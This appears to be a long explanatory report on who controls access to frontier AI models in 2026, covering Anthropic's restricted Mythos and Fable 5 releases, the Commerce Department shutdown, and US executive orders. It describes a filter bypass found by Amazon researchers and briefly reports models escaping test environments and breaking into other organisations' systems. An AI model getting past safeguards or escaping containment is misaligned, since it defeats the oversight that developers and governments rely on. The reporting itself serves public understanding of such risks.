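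The arrangement depends on the filters working. In April outsiders could not send requests to Mythos, but every Fable 5 customer now sends requests to the same weights that the selected partners use. Anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards on a whole class of harmful tasks, would have much of what Glasswing partners have. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for one, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out, and aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can catch people before they use one on a large scale.

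Anthropic has since released newer versions of Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for that version, states that access to version 5.1 was still limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

### How many flaws did anyone fix?

The argument for choosing the first users is that defenders can repair their software before attackers get a similar model. In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical.

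Repairs were much slower, at least in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Reviewers at security firms, and in a few cases at Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 confirmed fixes from 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity.

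Anthropic had reasonable explanations in May. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some fixes go unannounced. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly with worthless bug reports other people had generated with AI, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down.

Six months later, the numbers had barely improved. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted 37,966 findings by 9 November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. It had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

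Dividing 217 by 37,966 would understate the programme's results, because Anthropic had made fewer than a fifth of the findings public and maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The count also leaves out repairs that companies made to their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox alone outnumber VulnCheck's total. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or few of the flaws may have been worth attacking.

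The head start seems to have helped companies that own their code and employ engineers to repair it. It helped volunteers much less, and they needed people's time more than a better model. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product, fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model. These customers were large organisations working on their own code, so comparing them with volunteers is unfair, but their results show that a good deal of defensive work did not require a restricted model. OpenAI's Patch the Planet, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, is meant to help open-source projects fix the flaws that are found. More than 30 projects, including curl, had joined when ITPro reported on it.

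If Anthropic's June prediction is right, other companies will have models as capable as Mythos between December 2026 and June 2027. Many of the flaws Mythos has found in open-source software will probably still be unfixed by then.

### What the chosen organisations gain

The first partners were among the richest companies in the world. Several also have close commercial ties to Anthropic, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell its models and supply much of its computing power. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early experience with Mythos presumably gives them an advantage over smaller competitors that had to wait. Partners also benefited in ways other than patching. One bank used Mythos to detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, an option that banks outside the programme did not have.

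Anthropic answers that the partners' customers benefit too. Billions of people use software from Apple, Google or Microsoft, and they receive the fixes without having access to the model. This is a good argument for admitting such companies first, but a weaker one for the other commercial uses or for choosing between two security firms of similar quality. Admitting more organisations reduces the advantage of having access but increases the risk that someone misuses the model or steals an account. Anthropic could not tell in advance how many partners would be too many.

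Anthropic also gains influence, because companies and governments that want early access have a reason to stay on good terms with it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's work on security, defence and public policy as parts of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and that nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He points out that banks obey their supervisors because governments can impose serious penalties, while Anthropic's voluntary monitors have no such force behind them.

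Amodei partly accepts the first point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a strategy in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices, recruits and customers reward it for them, and competitors feel pressure to copy them. He admits that this works best for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Withholding Mythos from paying customers for two months must have cost it something. But if the strategy works as he describes, the sacrifice is hard to separate from the commercial benefit, and Karpf objects that outsiders should not have to work out which is driving a decision.

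### What developers use themselves

The people with the most access to a restricted model work for its developer. While most of the public's biology questions to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's protein designers were using Mythos 5 and reported that it sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Nine of the 14 proteins in one of their studies yielded strong drug candidates, which Anthropic is now investigating itself. *dario, please!* (2026), a post on the blog POP RDI; RET;, complains that the cure-all "is gated for you and me" while Anthropic hires biologists and keeps the discoveries. Anthropic says it restricts the model because the same skills could help someone design a dangerous virus. Its planned programme for outside biologists would narrow the gap in access, but would start with a small number of researchers chosen by Anthropic.

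A developer can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. If that speeds up its research, the developer could move further ahead of its customers and competitors with each generation, without selling anything. Outsiders might not know how far ahead it was.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced limits on both the release and the internal use of its models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He added that the company had restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Separately, it postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its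 share price rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors did not expect the limits to ruin the company.

A pause in releases widens the gap between a developer and its customers if staff keep using the unreleased model, and it cannot close the gap by itself. Limits on internal use matter more here. Anthropic is trying a new limit, under which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more powerful. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, whenever a model is significantly more capable than those before it. He would also let the government block internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

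Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. These are median results from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that if progress became very fast, even the longer wait would leave a developer's staff far ahead of the public.

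Anthropic has given the outside evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have, which should make it harder for the company to break its own rules unnoticed. The 14-day wait is still an experiment, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

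## The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

For only three days, Anthropic had the final say over who could use its newest models. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to deny all foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut down both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

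### From release to withdrawal and back

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests that got past the model's filters. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and, as Fortune (2026) reports, has invested about $8 billion in the company and committed up to $25 billion more. It had a lot to lose from a shutdown, which probably made officials take its report more seriously.

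Accounts differ about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the government asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time without details of the security concern, and that until then the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding but obeyed it within hours. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

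Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order on Mythos 5. Some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when to restore Mythos 5 to the company's other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

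### An export licence for a hosted model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive goods and technologies American companies need a licence to export. It usually does this through public rules, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice, effective at once, that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company supplied the models without one.

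Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing this, but it knows of no precedent for using the second power against all foreigners, regardless of their country or intended use.

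The order also applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents, so a French accountant in Boston with a green card could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but a French colleague on a temporary work visa could not. Anthropic could not have told them apart by email address, payment card or internet address. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and could not build one quickly enough.

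Business customers made it harder to limit access to Americans. A company's own software may send Fable 5 requests on behalf of hundreds of employees and contractors, and Anthropic sees only the company's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that customers might have to check their users' nationality themselves, including people who reached the model indirectly through sales or programming tools. Every customer would have needed such checks before Anthropic could safely reopen the service to Americans alone.

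Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep using both models, but their foreign colleagues could not. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this might prevent some of the researchers who could fix the problem from using the model.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the order had a plausible legal basis but that much depended on what Commerce was controlling. Export law fits a model's weights best, but customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect hardly anyone except foreign employees. Commerce could perhaps treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, since they might contain information needed to build software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the filters could not be trusted to block them.

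The hardest claim to defend is that using the model is itself an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce might reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because a skilled programmer can also reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

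Legion, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court had very little time to rule on the question.

### Why published weights would have stayed in use

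A single letter was enough to shut the models down because Anthropic and its cloud partners held every authorised copy. Once their servers stopped accepting requests, customers could not run the models. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people around the world could have downloaded them by that Friday and kept using them whatever Anthropic did. Commerce would have had to find each holder, and many would have been outside its reach. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, says this makes downloadable models attractive to governments that do not want to depend on another country.

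Export law would also have worked against Commerce, because it exempts software that is already widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review suggests that even Anthropic, which had published nothing, might have tried to use this exemption. Commerce could still have acted before publication. Afterwards, it could perhaps have pressed American cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would have hurt customers without their own hardware but would not have recalled existing copies.

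### What the Amazon report proved

Sacks said the bypass could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon, but Anthropic examined the same report and concluded that the flaws were minor and already known. It found that weaker models could find them too, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the one demonstration of an attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the year before.

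Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others broadly supported it. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* called it odd that the abilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

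Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessing models.

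Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models does not fully answer the government's concern. Haiku 4.5 is incapable of Mythos-level hacking however a request is worded, whereas Fable 5 is capable of it, and only the safeguards keep the public from using that ability. If a simple rewording got past the filters on a harmless task, officials could reasonably ask what else it would get past. Anthropic answered that the technique had only let through probably innocent requests that the filters block as a safety margin, and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

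The way the dispute ended favours Anthropic's account. Commerce lifted the controls after the company added a filter aimed at this one technique. Officials would probably not have accepted that fix if they still believed the safeguards as a whole were failing.

### What Anthropic changed to get the models back

The new filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When the technique does get through, according to Anthropic, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. This makes Fable 5 somewhat worse for its users, while other models would still give them the answers it is meant to prevent. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, even though it was one of the models that could find the same flaws.

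Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with the tests.
- It will quickly report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and set aside computing power for government testing.
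- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Neither side had an agreed scale to refer to on 12 June. The draft rates a bypass by how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could learn it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure.

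The Commerce Department controlled whether Anthropic could sell the model, and that was enough to get the filters changed, even though the department never altered the model's weights or filters itself.

### Customers mostly stayed

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations relied on it. For this reason, Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, judged the immediate impact to be limited. The most exposed companies were those whose software switched automatically to the newest Claude model.

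Ramp, a financial technology company, tracks what American businesses pay for. Its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* shows that the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4% in June, the month of the shutdown, and reached 43.5% in July. Of the businesses that spent money on AI, only 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July used the platforms that mainly offer open-weight and Chinese models. A reposted news article, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, reports that the shutdown hurt Anthropic's revenue growth in June but that growth has since recovered.

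These figures do not cover foreign businesses, which had more reason to leave. Another source is traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of this traffic fell from 20.7% in the week Fable 5 came out to 17.6% at the end of June. Over the same weeks, the share of the Chinese GLM models rose from almost nothing to 6.7%, and the article concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers.

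The numbers do not really support that. Z.ai, which makes GLM, released a strong and much cheaper model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, and would have gained traffic anyway. The four most used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese before GLM-5.2 appeared. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that the order did not affect, lost 4.3 percentage points of share over the same two weeks, more than Anthropic's 3.1. Because total traffic on OpenRouter was growing, Anthropic was still handling about a fifth more text at the end of June than in the week before Fable 5's release, though it probably lost some of the extra traffic from the launch because of the shutdown.

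In its first month back, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which attributes the low share to the model's high price.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Foreign governments had to take the problem to Washington rather than to Anthropic. The British government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, as The Next Web reported. American officials preferred to lift the controls for everyone at once, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The European Union, whose cybersecurity agency ENISA was among those cut off, also had to negotiate with Washington, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5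 ban* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected reactions from European politicians, many of whom spoke of a plug that somebody else could pull. The European Union gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from abroad. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. France's Mistral is the only European developer near the frontier, but its models are well behind the American ones.

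On 3 June, before the shutdown, the European Commission published the European Technological Sovereignty Package, a plan that includes tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. More data centres would help Europeans train their own models or run open-weight ones, but they would not have kept Fable 5 available, because Commerce's order applied to foreign users wherever the servers were. The plan also does less for European suppliers than its title suggests, since only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, but Commerce could send OpenAI the same kind of order.

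Britain is trying to develop a model of its own. The London company Cosine is training a programming model, Lumen Sovereign, under a £500 million government programme. BT, Lloyds and BAE Systems are among the institutions helping to shape the model. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* gives a delivery target of late 2026. Even if Cosine meets that target, one programming model will not replace everything that British organisations rent from American companies.

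Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models and ally with like-minded countries. If the gap in ability is only a few percentage points, she doubts closing it is worth the cost. This advice is sensible for office work but less so for cyber defence. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that mid-sized countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee might have given the British government something to invoke in June, though a government that believes its own security is at stake may not honour it.

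In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Louise Marie Hurel argues that Washington is making access to frontier models a national security matter, decided by a few people out of public view. She expects three longer-term effects. Rules on access will differ from one developer and government to the next. Countries shut out of American models will put more effort into national models and Chinese open-weight ones. And each developer, negotiating alone with Washington, will find it hard to refuse what officials ask. She wants published standards for who gets access and on what grounds. She contrasts the EU's AI Act, which sets out in law when European officials may demand access to a model, with Trump's executive order of 2 June. The order invites developers to show officials certain new models before release, but the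 threshold for choosing those models is classified.

Anthropic's four commitments fit Hurel's third point well, because the company made them while the government was deciding whether it could sell its best product. The evidence for the second point is weaker so far, because most of the national projects that politicians cited in June had begun earlier, and buyers had already been moving towards cheap Chinese models for months.

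### An emergency stop without rules

The shutdown showed that a hosted model can be stopped quickly. Anthropic removed two frontier models from use worldwide within hours and later restored them undamaged. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case that, if officials believe foreigners may be able to use a model for cyberattacks, the cautious course is to stop access first and examine the technical evidence afterwards. If the Amazon report had revealed a general failure of the filters, nearly three weeks without a new model would have been a small loss. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous releases, and Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days before the order.

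Amodei had also asked for outside assessments and protection against political favouritism, and the June order came with neither. Commerce acted through a private letter. Kessler confirmed that Commerce had not consulted the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, and said it did not have to. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government could rule out that Commerce meant to punish the company, though these facts do not prove it.

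Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House complained to Lutnick on 18 June, sending him twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether open-weight models with the same abilities remained unrestricted, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called the affair an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the same bureau was letting companies sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

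Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in Trump's executive order of 2 June. Developers may therefore treat the process as compulsory, although no law requires them to follow it.

In July, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Later that month, the Democrat Ted Lieu, one of the four who wrote to Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a frontier model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Amazon bypass, which led to no known harm, would probably not have counted as a catastrophic incident.

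## The United States government's part in choosing early users

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The executive order invites developers to show powerful new models to the government before other outsiders use them, and officials then help choose who gets access next. Taking part is voluntary. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and it binds private companies only if a law gives the president power over them.

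The Trump administration was at first hostile to AI rules. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, recounts that Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order in January 2025 and told agencies that December to challenge state AI laws. By May 2026, his officials wanted to see new models early. On 5 May, according to the consultancy EY, the administration announced that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for assessing models, had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access before release. The White House also drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports from Politico, but shelved it when companies and some of its own officials worried about the effect on innovation. Trump later signed a version that reduced the period to 30 days.

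### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is published in full in the Federal Register. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system with other officials.

The order required officials to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how good a model is at hacking and related tasks, and to decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Only cyber ability counts, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus but was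 poor at hacking, although Anthropic restricts its own models because of both kinds of risk.

They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask whether a model in development is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so a public release could follow within days, months later or never.

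Officials must protect the developer's secrets while they have access, but the order does not specify whether they would use the model on the developer's servers or receive a copy of the weights. This matters because a developer can end access to its servers but cannot easily take back a copy.

The framework is also meant to let developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. The order includes no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for resolving disagreements between developers and the government over them. Section 2 separately directs CISA to help certain organisations get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which were unlikely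 to get a place in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. Tech Policy Press points out that both the May draft and the final order rule out mandatory approval. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the House's AI caucus, thought this made the order too weak. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, he complained that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review."

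Under a standard clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. So a hospital that officials left off a list, or a developer whose chosen partner they rejected, could not sue under the order.

### From the order to the partner lists

OpenAI limited its June release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers, before the agencies had finished the framework. A short customer list alone is not evidence that the government chose the customers, since Anthropic had selected its own partners for Mythos in April. The clearest documented case of officials choosing users is the Commerce Department's decision to exempt some organisations from its ban on Mythos 5, but it did so under export law, not the June order.

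The evidence that the government approves partner lists more generally comes from anonymous sources. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval, whereas the developers had previously decided for themselves. The two sources could be officials, company employees or lobbyists, who would each have different reasons to talk.

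The White House replied that participation was "voluntary", in effect denying that it approves releases, since a developer that is free to stay out does not need permission. But CNBC's sources could still be right, because a developer could join the programme by choice and then need officials to agree to each name on its list. The word "collaborate" in the order would cover either that arrangement or one in which officials only made suggestions.

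Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse for software flaws that section 2 of the order required within 30 days. Constantin also describes it as the programme through which the government is taking over decisions about early users, but the published descriptions do not give it that role. The White House launched it on 14 July, twelve days late. Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, describes a body that pools reports of flaws in critical infrastructure, ranks them and coordinates the repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists the White House, CISA and the Treasury and Defense departments as members, along with open-source organisations and infrastructure companies that the administration did not name. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order repairs. At the launch, the administration had not announced which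 agency would run it or how it would protect the data, although a list of unrepaired flaws in power stations and banks would be very valuable to an attacker.

The experts Geller consulted a month later for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought that the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to repair first. That would be useful because Glasswing produced far more reports than volunteer maintainers could deal with. A good ranking would let them spend their time on the worst flaws, though it would not give them more time.

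### A finished framework that nobody published

In late July, it was still unclear how the review of frontier models would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). An official then told reporters that the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The agencies had met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

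The White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to a Fortune story listed in the newsletter in which Nolan (2026) covered smaller developers' complaints. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were mostly left out of that preview, and by early September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the government to publish the document. CBS News confirmed that month, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the government had not published it.

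The companies that wanted to use the models were no better informed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that a place in the trusted-partner programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", and reports that people outside the administration were generally confused about the programme.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers have since continued to set their own limits, as Anthropic did when it paused releases in November.

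### Two documents about "super intelligence"

On 29 September Trump signed two more documents, an executive order about terminology and a voluntary agreement with six companies. They are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "super intelligence". The page with the executives' signatures belongs to the agreement, although *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats it as part of the executive order.

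According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence". Federal agencies must use the new term in their letters, reports and websites, although existing rules, contracts and grants can keep the old one. As Stanciuc explains, the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI. That includes a program that recommends films, so the term has little to do with superintelligence in the usual sense, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Trump had asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November) to draft a new legal definition for Congress. The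 order itself changes nobody's access to a model, but a narrower definition could affect which systems other laws cover if Congress adopted it.

Trump signed the safety agreement at the White House with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the agreement with incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had got out of their test environments, in several cases into other organisations' systems.

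Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord, in which each company promises four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking during training and use. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems found. The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards.

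Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies presumably choose their own auditors, and none of the reported terms requires them to publish the results or sets a penalty for ignoring them. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled. The accord's text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

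The accord concerns how each company supervises itself, and the terms reported in the press do not settle most questions of access and control.

| Question | Order of 2 June | Order of 29 September | Accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use a new model early? | The government for up to 30 days, then partners it helps to choose, if the developer takes part | No provision | No provision |
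| Who holds the weights? | No provision, beyond protecting what developers share | No provision | No provision |
| Who can change the model? | No provision | No provision | The company, which promises to fix problems that its teams and auditors find |
| Who can stop it? | No provision | No provision | No provision |

The bottom row is perhaps the most surprising. Commerce still has whatever power export law gave it in June, and neither September document limits that power or sets out when officials should use it, even though the Fable 5 shutdown happened between the June order and those two documents.

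### Is it a licence?

Conner's full title calls the result of the June order a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". Under a licensing system, an activity is illegal until an official permits it, but the order does not forbid anything. The best evidence for Conner's description comes from outside the order.

The statement about licensing applies only to section 3, so it does not stop an agency from using a different law, as Commerce did ten days later. After the July warning from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, a developer that declines to show officials its new model has to consider that it might get a letter like Anthropic's at the start of a product launch. Few companies would take that risk to avoid a 30-day review. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Skadden, interprets the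 order more mildly, as a sign that models with advanced hacking abilities may need closer coordination between government and industry.

The licensing comparison is weaker in other respects. The government is not known to have punished any developer for staying out, and 30 days is a short wait compared with approval times for medicines or aircraft. Fable 5 does not fit either side's argument well. The government had reportedly approved its release, so Anthropic had cooperated but got no protection in return. A developer with an actual licence could at least cite it in court, and the agency would normally have to give reasons for revoking it.

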